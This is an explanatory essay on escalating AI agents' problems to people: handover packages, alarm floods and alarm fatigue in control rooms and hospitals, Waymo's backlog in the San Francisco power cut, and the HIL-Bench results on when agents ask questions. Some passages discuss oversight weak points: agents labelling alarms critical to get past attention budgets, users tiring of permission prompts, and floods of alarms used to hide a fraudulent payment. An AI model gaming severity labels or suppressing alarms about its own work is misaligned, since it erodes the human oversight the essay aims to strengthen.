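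A case could also include a list of every person and system that has handled it, so that the harness can avoid sending it to the same agent twice. A simple count of retries also works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes a glucose-monitoring system in which one agent drafts advice and another checks its safety. After two failed retries, the system stops the exchange and flags the case for human review. A company should still send a test escalation occasionally to check that a person answers, because another team may have automated the queue that receives those flags.

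### Timers and the next recipient

The timer for acceptance has to leave enough time for the work that follows. Suppose someone needs 10 minutes to check the $60,000 payment and another 10 to reach the bank, which can cancel it until 03:00. Someone then has to accept the case by 02:40, which is 26 minutes after the alarm. If each person gets 8 minutes to respond, the harness can call three people in turn. If each has a 60% chance of answering, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The true figure is probably lower, because a public holiday could make all three hard to reach. Calling all three at once would be faster, but it would wake more people, and each might leave the case to the others.

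Grigat, Masson and Schumann (2026), in *Doberman*, describe a working system built on repeated messages. Doberman monitors temperatures, pressures and fluid levels in physics experiments at the University of Freiburg. The most complex of these has about 400 kg of xenon and 300 sensors, and a small on-call team. An alarm proceeds as follows:

1. It starts at a base level set for the sensor.
2. After sending a message, the software stays silent about that alarm for a set time, to avoid flooding people.
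3. If the alarm still hasn't cleared, the software sends another message. After a set number of these, the level rises.
4. The level determines who gets the next message and how. Routine shift workers come first and experts later, by email, text message or automated phone call.

A laboratory could have its software email the shift workers twice before phoning an expert. The software would keep escalating until the alarm cleared, even if someone had read the messages. This catches a case that someone accepted and then forgot, but it could also wake an expert while a shift worker is already repairing the fault. To make that less likely, the laboratory could allow more time between messages once someone has accepted the case.

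Doberman also sends a heartbeat to a computer elsewhere, such as in another building, in case its main server fails. One detector in a remote underground laboratory ran for several years without unscheduled downtime. Grigat and colleagues don't report how often alarms escalated or how fast people responded, so it is hard to say how much the alarm rules contributed.

Doberman raises the level as time passes. A robot dog for older people who live alone, which Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, built as a prototype, also responds to new evidence. When its camera or microphone picks up signs of trouble, it asks "Are you okay?" and waits for an answer. The software adds up the signs it has detected, up to a maximum of 1:

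*score* = 0.55 × fall + 0.35 × prolonged lying + 0.25 × closed eyes + 0.50 × distressed speech

Each sign counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The robot waits 20 seconds if the score is at least 0.9, 40 seconds if at least 0.7, and 60 seconds otherwise. If the person hasn't confirmed that they are safe by then, the robot sounds an alarm and can email or text their contacts. If the person calls for help, the robot skips the wait.

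New evidence can bring the deadline forward but never push it back:

*new deadline* = min(*current deadline*, *now* + *wait for the current score*)

A fall at 0 seconds sets the deadline at 60 seconds. If the robot detects at 7 seconds that the person is lying down, the score reaches 0.9 and the deadline moves to 7 + 20 = 27 seconds. The evidence of a fall expires after 30 seconds, so if the robot detects only at 50 seconds that the person is lying down, the score is 0.35. The wait for that score is 60 seconds, but the deadline stays at 60 seconds instead of moving to 50 + 60 = 110. It also stays at 60 if the camera detects nothing new, which is sensible because a lack of new evidence doesn't mean the person got up.

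The robot escalates when it gets no reply, because someone who has fainted can't answer, but neither can someone who is asleep. Lying down with closed eyes scores 0.60, so the robot waits the full 60 seconds, though a person who sleeps through the question will still set off the alarm. Meng and colleagues recognize this risk and haven't yet tested ordinary activities such as napping.

The timers worked in all 105 automated trials and in 25 trials in which one researcher acted out falls and other signs. These trials tested only the decision to send an alarm, since they ended when the robot entered emergency mode and nobody measured whether the emails and texts reached anyone.

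### What a person needs to take over

A person who takes over the whole job needs more than the alarm contains, and the agent may no longer be running to explain. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends transferring the conversation log, the original request, any partial results and the state of the task at the moment of failure, with a summary of what the agent was trying to do and what triggered the handover. For the invoice job, the package could contain:

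- **The goal**, in the original words: match 400 supplier invoices to payments in the bank feed.
- **The work done**: 250 matches, where the harness saved them, and a note that the agent has released no payments.
- **The attempts that failed**: a second identical request returned the same 250 lines, so there is no point in trying a third.
- **The reason for escalating**: the feed is 150 lines short, and the agent needs approval to change its request.
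- **The saved state for resuming**: the 150 invoices on hold, the next step, and the identifier of the open question.

Like the alarm, the package should show which parts come from records and which from the model. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted tasks from other agents, includes a sample note divided this way. One part lists the changed files, the last test command and its result. The other gives the previous agent's understanding of the problem, its remaining doubts and its suggested next step.

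An agent's notes may disagree with its saved files. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) argues that a handover should reconcile partial accounts of the same situation instead of summarizing whichever one is available. If the notes list 250 matches and the saved file has 248, the handover package should include the discrepancy, since a tidy summary would probably leave it out.

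Sending all this doesn't ensure that the recipient understands it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looked at handovers in three commercial products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce. All three pass on the conversation or a summary, but their documentation doesn't show that the recipient understands it. For an expensive decision, the harness could have the recipient answer one question first, such as how many of the invoices still lack confirmation from the bank. For a routine decision, this would only be a nuisance.

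### When people took over at Alibaba

The best field evidence on what happens after a handover comes from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024, with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. The company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard requests, which made up about 6% of chats, while still handling other requests themselves. The other 345 workers handled all requests without the agent.

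Monitoring software passed a chat to the supervising worker if the request went beyond the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or if the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional escalation). Workers could also step in before the software did. The researchers matched each chat that the agent had started with a similar one handled entirely by a person in the other group:

| How the chat went | Chats with the agent | Duration | Customers who came back within a week about the same issue | Rating, from 1 to 5 |
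|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The durations are the published figures, which are differences on a logarithmic scale stated directly as percentages. After exact conversion, the increases are about 21%, 50% and 10%, and the saving is 48%.

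After a technical escalation, workers maintained the quality of service but took longer. After an emotional escalation, when the customer was already frustrated, they did much worse and seemed to try less hard. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after technical escalations, and did less to seek information and offer solutions, though they showed about as much empathy as in other chats. The researchers suggest that workers put in less effort when they think a chat is beyond saving. Pay may also have contributed, since workers earned a quality bonus on other chats but not on these.

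Emotional escalations came later in the chat than the other two kinds, so the researchers conclude that people should step in early. This is reasonable, but the experiment didn't randomize when people stepped in. The matched chats were similar at the start, before anyone knew which customers would become frustrated. The emotional group contains only chats that went badly, while many of its matches presumably went well, so part of the gap between the two groups would probably exist even if people had stepped in at the right time. Ratings also fell by 0.86 in chats that no person entered, so customers may have disliked the agent itself. The rise in repeat contacts is better evidence that stepping in late failed, because chats without an escalation showed no such rise.

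The lesson also depends on what gets worse during the delay, such as a customer's patience, which isn't a factor with a bank feed. The question about smaller pages can wait from 02:14 until eight without becoming harder to answer, but an answer about the $60,000 payment may be useless after three.

Coding falls somewhere in between. When Gulati and colleagues tested agents on one set of software repairs, those that never learned a missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts in 46% of cases. Supplying the goal 10% of the way through raised this to 86%, and supplying it at 90% raised it to 71%. Late help was therefore useful, but the average number of unnecessary actions before it arrived grew from 0.7 to 10.4. On a set of simulated office tasks, when the missing goal was supplied made no reliable difference, probably because the agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions.

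### Returning the answer

Once someone has decided, the harness has to connect the answer to the right paused job. In the *Five-Plane* design, the system registers the pending question, notifies the authority and feeds the reply into the suspended run. UiPath lets developers choose what happens after each answer. For example, "Approve smaller pages" could let the agent continue, and "we'll download the statement ourselves" could end its run.

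An approval doesn't prove that the fix worked. Doberman assigns an identifier to each device command, and the program controlling the device confirms the command only after carrying it out. The invoice harness could likewise keep the case open until it has all 400 payments. If the smaller pages return only 380, it should send the case back to the same person with its history, so nobody has to start over from a new alarm.

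### Reusing stored answers

People soon tire of answering the same question repeatedly. UiPath's *Agent memory* describes a feature, still in preview, that stores the details of each escalation along with the person's comment and decision. Before the agent raises the same kind of escalation again, it searches these past cases. If the closest match is similar enough, the agent applies the earlier decision and continues without asking. Several agents can share one memory, so one agent can reuse an answer given to another.

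An agent that reuses an earlier answer can go wrong when two cases look alike but differ in the one detail that matters. *HiMA-Ecom* (2025) gives the example of an agent that received an addition problem, recalled an earlier one with the same structure but different numbers, and gave the old answer. In the invoice job, an accountant might confirm that an unfamiliar $60,000 payment was a tax bill, and a fraudulent $61,000 payment the next month could look very similar.

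Reusing answers also concentrates mistakes. Suppose an accountant answers wrongly 5% of the time and a question comes up 40 times. If the accountant answers it afresh each time and the mistakes are independent, two answers will be wrong on average. If the agent stores the first answer and reuses it, the average is still two, but there is a 5% chance that all 40 are wrong. Separate answers might also contradict each other, which would alert someone to the problem.

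UiPath's *Configuring agent memory* describes controls that let a company set how close a match must be, give more weight to fields that define the case, test which past answers the agent would apply, and disable or delete stored answers. For payments, giving the account number more weight is not enough, and the harness should require it to match exactly. Stored answers also need an expiry date, because suppliers change banks and companies change their rules.

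It is safer to reuse the reasoning behind an earlier answer without the details of the old case. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each stored insight to the run it came from. Under its instructions, a customer-service agent should learn from that run how the policy applied, but never which order to act on. An invoice agent could similarly learn that tax payments have no supplier invoice and that the tax office's account number identifies them, then check the number on each new payment. It should never reuse permission for an irreversible action, because the person who gave that permission was approving a different payment. The log should also mark every reused answer, or the company will count it as a human decision even though no person saw the new case.

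## Alarm floods and ignored alarms

Reusing stored answers cuts the number of questions that reach people. But a company that runs agents on thousands of tasks a day can still get more alarms than its staff can read, even with a good detector.

### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 tasks a day, and 1% of them need a person. A detector catches 95 of these 100 cases. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 9,900 tasks, which adds 495 alarms. The staff get 590 alarms, of which 16% are warranted. At four minutes each, the alarms take 39 hours of work a day.

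The table compares two ways to improve this detector:

| | Original detector | Catches 99% of cases | False alarms on only 0.5% of sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted alarms | 95 | 99 | 95 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 | about 50 |
| Share warranted | 16% | 17% | 66% |
| Work per day | 39 hours | 40 hours | under 10 hours |
| Missed cases | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Catching more cases hardly changes the workload, because almost all of it comes from sound tasks. If *b* is the share of tasks that need a person, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false alarm rate on the rest, the warranted share of alarms is

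*r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The share of alarms that are warranted falls as the agents get better. If only 0.1% of tasks need a person and the detector stays the same, fewer than 2% of its alarms are warranted. A company that upgrades its agents may therefore need a stricter detector.

Covering the alarms also takes more staff time than the 39 hours of work they create, because alarms bunch together by chance. If they were spread evenly over 24 hours, they would create about 1.6 hours of work every hour, and two people on duty could just keep up. A standard queueing formula, which assumes independent arrivals and handling times that vary widely around four minutes, gives an average wait of about eight minutes with two people on duty and less than one minute with three. Keeping three people on duty around the clock takes 72 hours of staff time a day.

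### Alarm rates in control rooms

ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a set of training slides from a control-system supplier, gives the alarm limits that EEMUA, the equipment users' association, recommends for process plants. An operator should get less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes of an upset. These limits come from the third edition of EEMUA's guide, which *Alarm Systems* (2024) has since replaced. IChemE describes an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes.

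The original detector raises 590 alarms a day, or about four every ten minutes, which is too many for one person by this standard. The detector with fewer false alarms raises almost exactly one every ten minutes.

On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the operators faced 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. That rate is 25 times EEMUA's limit for a plant upset.

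Besides the alarms, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, blames a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. An operator who read all 275 alarms would still have seen the valve shown as open. The alarm flood also left the operators less time to find this silent failure.

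People can also learn to ignore alarms long before an emergency. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant that exploded in 1998. Its operators routinely ignored alarms, which came at a rate of 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 in one incident. The daily rate works out to only two or three alarms every ten minutes, fewer than the original detector would produce.

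ABB attributes part of the growth in alarms to their falling cost. Until the 1970s, each alarm took up space on a control panel and needed its own engineering work, so someone had to justify it. Today an engineer can add one with a mouse click. With AI agents, adding one takes even less work, because a model can create a new warning during a run.

### How people respond to false alarms

Hospitals have measured the problem in the most detail. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled one of six serious heart rhythm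 problems and found that 88.8% were false. Many true alarms didn't call for action either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

Staff who hear this many alarms can stop noticing them, a problem clinicians call alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues recount a case from 2010 in which a patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

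A single case can't show how strong the effect is. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours and published the results in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015). In intensive care, 87.1% of the alarms about a patient's condition needed no action. On the general ward, 99.0% needed none. The researchers then estimated how long nurses took to check on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room:

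| Needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The differences between the bottom two rows could be due to chance. The study was also too small to adjust for workload. A very sick patient may set off more alarms and give the nurse more to do, which would slow responses even without alarm fatigue.

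A second study suggests that nurses ignore alarms selectively. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found that fewer than 1% of alarms needed action. The average response took at least seven minutes, but nurses reached the patients who needed action in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The hospital's researchers took this to mean that nurses were good at predicting which alarms mattered. However, responses got slightly slower with each hour of a shift.

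A nurse who knows the patient has a lot to base such a prediction on, but an accountant who gets "Invoice job: warning" from an agent has almost nothing, so I expect accountants to be worse at picking out the alarms that matter.

In the laboratory, people often respond to about as many alarms as they expect to be true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found this pattern in about 90% of their subjects. The other 10% responded to either all of the alarms or none of them.

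If the company's staff behaved like the 90% and couldn't tell warranted alarms from false ones, they would respond to 16% of the original detector's alarms and so deal with only about 15 of the 95 warranted ones. With the lower false alarm rate, they would deal with about 62. If the detector had the lower false alarm rate but caught only 80 of the 100 cases, staff would deal with about 49 of them, which is still more than with the original detector.

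These figures are only illustrative, since the effect of false alarms varies between experiments. In a driving experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. Some earlier driving studies also found that people followed warnings about equally often at different false alarm rates. One found a benefit from false alarms, because drivers who didn't trust the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

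### Permission prompts

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. A developer may see dozens of these prompts a day, and nearly all are for harmless actions, so the conditions resemble those on the general ward.

Experienced Claude Code users turn off approval prompts more often than new users do. They may be tired of the prompts or have good reason to trust the agent, but they also interrupt it more often, so they haven't all stopped paying attention.

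A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. If one command in 100 is harmful, a developer who judges every prompt correctly approves 99% of them, only slightly fewer than a developer who approves them all without reading. Response times are better evidence, because nobody can read a long command in half a second.

Showing users fewer prompts would probably help more than reminding them to read each one. The harness can allow commands that only read files in the project, block a short list of destructive ones, and ask the user about the rest. An allowed command might still do something its name doesn't suggest, as when a test script deletes a database. Running allowed commands in an isolated copy of the project limits that damage.

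### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some responses came late enough to add to the congestion.

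In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) reported videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves.

Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or how long the cars waited, so it is unclear how many of the stopped cars were waiting for an answer. According to the account, Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each request may have been sensible for the car that made it, but a car waiting at an intersection isn't in a safe state if hundreds of others are waiting too.

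Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to an article from Stanford CIS, a law and technology center. Clearing such a jam could mean moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote helpers treat each car as a separate case.

### Staffing for a shared cause

Staffing plans that assume requests for help are independent work well only while that assumption holds. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes on average, and each request takes a person one minute to answer. Then ten people are busy on average. Requests sometimes bunch up by chance, but 20 people are enough more than 99% of the time.

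If a power cut turns off traffic signals and 300 cars request help at about the same time, the 20 people need 15 minutes to answer them all, even with no other requests. Some cars then reach another dark signal and request help again.

A larger fleet can respond more slowly in an emergency because it needs fewer people per car in normal operation. With 10,000 cars making independent requests, about 130 people are enough more than 99% of the time. The fleet has ten times as many cars but needs only 6.5 times as many people, because chance peaks in requests from some cars coincide with lulls from others. If a power cut produces 3,000 requests at once, those 130 people need 23 minutes to handle them.

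Alarms from AI agents may share a cause even more often than alarms from cars do, because the agents can run on the same model, use the same harness and depend on the same tools. If a bank introduces a page limit overnight, every invoice agent that uses its feed could raise an alarm by morning. A model update could also make every agent in a company less confident on the same day.

Hiring enough people for the worst case would be very expensive, because answering 3,000 requests within a minute would take 3,000 people. A company needs a way to answer many requests with one decision, and a safe state that all its agents can enter at once. It should also restart the agents in waves, as Waymo did when returning its cars to their depots. If all 3,000 resume together and the fault remains, they will all request help again.

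Every remedy for a flood keeps some messages away from people, so each one can also hide a real problem.

### Removing alarms that need no response

The first remedy is to follow the control-room rule that every alarm must need a response, and to delete those that don't. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators need time to respond before the situation gets worse. Many alarms need no response at all. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cites a 1983 study in which operators acted on only 7% of alarms.

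Reducing the number of alarms can have a large effect. ABB describes a gas plant in Egypt where a review cut alarms from 400 to 8 every ten minutes, while shutdowns fell from 25 to 6 a year. ABB led this work and sells such reviews, and other changes at the plant may have contributed.

Removing an alarm that calls for no response can be dangerous, because the alarm may be an early sign of something worse. On the monitors that Drew and colleagues studied, a silent "Artifact" message means that the heart signal is noisy. If the noise continues, the monitor stops checking for abnormal heart rhythms, including lethal ones, and sounds an alarm. Nurses might reasonably want to remove the silent message, but a hospital that also removed the alarm would have no warning that the monitor had stopped checking.

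Before deleting an alarm, a company should identify what the condition behind it could lead to and which other alarm would catch that. It can also replay past incidents without the alarm to see whether anyone would have found out too late. The company should keep logging the event and add an alarm for a jump in its frequency. For example, three rounding differences a night need no response, but 3,000 probably mean someone has changed how the software handles currencies.

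### Grouping by cause

If many alarms have one cause, the harness can combine them. Drew and colleagues recommend this for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can last for days and set off alarms throughout. They would limit the alarm to when the rhythm starts and stops. In San Francisco, Waymo's system could similarly have asked one person whether the cars should treat all dark signals in a district as four-way stops. Waymo plans to move in this direction by giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

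Grouping can hide a case that looks like the others but has a different cause. Police were directing traffic at some of San Francisco's dark intersections, so a decision that suited most intersections could have been wrong at those. In the invoice job, the harness might add a payment to the group "missing from the bank feed" when the bank had actually rejected it. Once the missing lines arrived, someone would close the whole group, including the rejected payment.

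To prevent this, the harness should group alarms only when there is evidence of a shared cause, such as the same error from the same tool, and not just because they arrive at the same time. It should list every case in the group and check each one before closing it. Any case with a higher severity or an extra symptom should get its own alarm. For the cars, a police officer in the intersection would be an extra symptom.

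A group can also grow without anyone noticing. A person who accepted an alarm about 150 invoices should get a new message if the number reaches 1,500.

### Delays and hysteresis

Many alarms end before anyone could respond. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms from blood oxygen monitors lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. Delaying the sound by 30 seconds would have silenced those alarms and left about 74,000. Whether the delay would be safe depends on how much harm a baby can suffer in 30 seconds, which the alarm count doesn't show.

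Delaying an alarm leaves less time to respond. If the bank can cancel the suspicious $60,000 payment until 03:00, a ten-minute delay at 02:14 leaves 36 minutes to respond, but the same delay at 02:50 leaves none. A sensible rule would base the delay on the time remaining and allow no delay for critical alarms.

A delay can also miss a fault that comes and goes. If a tool fails for 25 seconds of every minute, an alarm with a 30-second delay never goes off, even though the tool is broken more than 40% of the time. A second rule that adds up the failures over an hour would catch it.

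Hysteresis keeps an alarm from repeatedly starting and stopping when a value hovers around a limit. For example, if an alarm starts when 100 invoices are on hold and stops when the number drops below 100, it will start and stop all night if the number moves between 98 and 102. With hysteresis, the alarm still starts at 100 but stops only below 50. ABB lists missing hysteresis as a common cause of nuisance alarms. IChemE's definition of an alarm flood works the same way. A flood starts at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends only when the rate falls below five.

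With this approach, a second fault can go unnoticed if it starts while the first alarm is still active. Suppose the number on hold falls from 100 to 60, then climbs to 140 because another supplier's file is corrupt. No new alarm sounds because the number never dropped below 50. The harness should send another message when the value gets clearly worse or a different cause appears.

### Temporary suppression

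When control-room operators know about a fault but can't fix it yet, they can shelve the alarm, which hides it for a set time. For example, if a bank has announced maintenance until four, nobody needs a message about its data feed every ten minutes until then.

Suppressing an alarm becomes dangerous when it continues after the reason for it has ended. For example, an alarm suppressed for the bank's maintenance may stay off for a month, even though the maintenance finished at four. Drew and colleagues report that clinicians sometimes permanently disable alarms that bother them, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned of deaths after staff silenced monitors.

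Every suppression should therefore expire automatically, include the name of the person who requested it, and be narrow. "Hide timeouts from this bank until four" is reasonable, but "hide tool failures" would also hide a broken payroll system. ABB's slides include a limit of fewer than 30 shelved alarms and a target of zero unauthorized suppressions, and they list shift handover among the procedures a plant needs. A finance team could start each day with a list of suppressed alarms, so that the morning shift knows what the night shift turned off.

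An agent should not be able to suppress alarms about its own work. If it has a good reason to consider an alarm false, it can attach the reason and let a person decide. When a suppression expires, the harness should immediately check the condition again, since a fault that began during the suppression may not produce a new event.

### Attention budgets

The last remedy is to decide how many alarms people can handle and send no more than that. Zhang and colleagues tested limits on how many questions a single agent could ask. A company with many agents also needs a shared limit, because a hundred agents that ask two questions each still produce 200 questions.

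Suppose two people can each spend six hours a day on alarms. At four minutes per alarm, they can handle 180 of the original detector's 590. If the harness picks the 180 at random, they will include about 29 of the 95 warranted alarms and leave out 66. Ranking alarms by the expected benefit of a response should do better, but nobody will see the cases that are mistakenly ranked too low.

The tasks behind the other 410 alarms should stay on hold where that is safe. The harness should also report how many alarms it held back, and a person can then read a random sample of them each week. If the ranking works, few alarms in the sample should be warranted. If about 16% are warranted, the ranking is no better than chance.

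If critical alarms are exempt from the budget, agents that know this may label more of their alarms critical, which is another reason to let a fixed rule set the severity. The budget should also reserve some capacity for each source of alarms. Otherwise, one faulty agent could use up the whole budget, and someone who wanted to hide a fraudulent payment could do the same on purpose by first setting off hundreds of harmless alarms.

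## Measuring whether the right cases reach people

Reading a sample of held-back alarms shows whether the harness ranked them well, but it misses cases that never raised an alarm. Counting those requires a complete list of the tasks that needed a person, which nobody has for live work. In a test, researchers can plant problems and count how many the agent escalates to a person.

### Tasks with planted gaps

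Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, did this with 300 tasks that strong models could already solve. Half are repairs to real software projects, and half are questions that the agent answers by writing a database query. In each task, the researchers removed or muddled three to five pieces of information. They call these gaps blockers, and there are 1,131 in total:

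- **Missing information** accounts for 42%. One task asks the agent to count "quick pit stops" but gives no time limit.
- **Ambiguous requests** account for 36%. "Countries in the Middle East", for example, means different lists to different people.
- **Contradictions** account for 22%. One question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

A blocker tests judgment only if the agent can't get past it by guessing and can finish the task once it has the answer. The researchers therefore discarded tasks that models passed more than 5% of the time when they had no way to ask, and required at least one model to pass close to 90% of the time when given every answer. Human reviewers checked each task in five or six rounds and rejected blockers with more than one right answer, as well as missing values that an experienced developer could guess, such as a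 retry count of three.

Agents discover most blockers only during the work. An agent may have to open the database before it finds seven similar rating columns and no way to tell which one the question means. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and a way to ask, but no access to the database. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had access. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would therefore do badly, as it would in the invoice job, where it learns that the feed is short only after requesting it.

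A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, stands in for the human. It compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". A question that covers several blockers gets at most one answer. The model accepted 91% of the questions that human labelers had marked relevant. The fixed replies make results repeatable, but a real colleague would ask what a vague question meant, and might be busy or wrong.

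### Ask-F1

The benchmark's main score combines precision and recall:

*precision* = relevant questions / all questions

*recall* = blockers resolved / all blockers

*Ask-F1* = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5 = 0.80 and its precision is 4/50 = 0.08. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80/0.88, or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%. If the agent had resolved the same four blockers with only six questions, it would have scored 73%.

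Ask-F1 doesn't account for the cost of an unnecessary question or a missed blocker. An agent that asks one relevant question and misses the other four blockers scores 33%, more than twice as much as the agent that asks 50 questions. If a question costs $5 and a missed blocker costs $50, this ranking is right, because the first agent costs $205 and the second costs $300. If a missed blocker costs $500, the ranking is wrong, because the first agent costs $2,005 and the second costs $750.

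The published definition also counts a repeated question as relevant, so an agent could raise its precision by asking about the same blocker twice.

### The original results

The results that Trinh and colleagues published for four models are now mainly of historical interest. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds, a measure known as Pass@3:

| Model | Database queries, full information | Database queries, had to ask | Software repairs, full information | Software repairs, had to ask |
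|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

For both kinds of task combined, the researchers report ranges of 75% to 89% when the agent had full information and 4% to 24% when it had to decide whether to ask.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, and about half of those were relevant. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% were relevant. Claude asked 4.7 questions per software repair, more than the average number of blockers, but resolved only 35% of the blockers.

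The pass rates understate the models' judgment because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. Claude resolved 61% of the blockers in database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. With three independent attempts, it would succeed at least once in about 36% of tasks, close to the 39.3% it achieved.

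Training can improve an agent's questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 120 tasks of one kind at a time. The model earned 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it earned up to one more point, in proportion to the share of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one therefore adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points. Asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of finding a new blocker is above about 15%. A company where interruptions do more harm would need a larger penalty.

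According to Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, training raised Ask-F1 by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software repairs. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions about software, which suggests it learned something general about when to ask. But the researchers tested only 30 tasks of each kind, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

Every task in the benchmark has blockers, so a model could also learn that something is always missing. Claude Opus 4.6 asked roughly two irrelevant questions per database task. If it did the same on 10,000 tasks a day, of which only 100 had blockers, people would get about 20,000 needless questions and fewer than 250 useful ones. It would probably ask less when its instructions were complete, but the benchmark can't measure how much less because none of its tasks have complete instructions.

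### Effects of tools and instructions

An agent's harness, as well as its model, affects whether it asks the user questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the benchmark's tasks on coding products that developers use. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3%. Both products have a built-in tool for asking the user, but the agents rarely used it. Some harnesses discourage or block questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code.

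The researchers then added detailed instructions on when and how to ask, and a second tool for asking. Codex rose to 53%, but Claude Code reached only 15%. The agents used the new tool much more than the built-in one, though both did the same job.

The same wording affected the two products very differently. When the researchers told the agents that they had to ask questions or fail the task, Codex went from asking 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7, while Claude Code asked only 0.9 more. Claude Code responded better when the researchers stopped allowing it to skip questions that the existing code seemed to answer. That change had no effect on Codex because it was already asking about as many questions as it could.

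A company can therefore change how often its agents ask questions by rewording their instructions, without changing the model, but it has to test the wording on its own harness. The test should include tasks that need no questions, because telling an agent that it must ask could lead it to ask many unnecessary questions on ordinary work.

### Scores in December 2026

In early December 2026, the top four models in the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page were Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33, Grok 4.7 at 76.00 and Muse Ember 1.0 at 74.00. The text on the same page still named Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24%, although its score in the ranking was 38.33.

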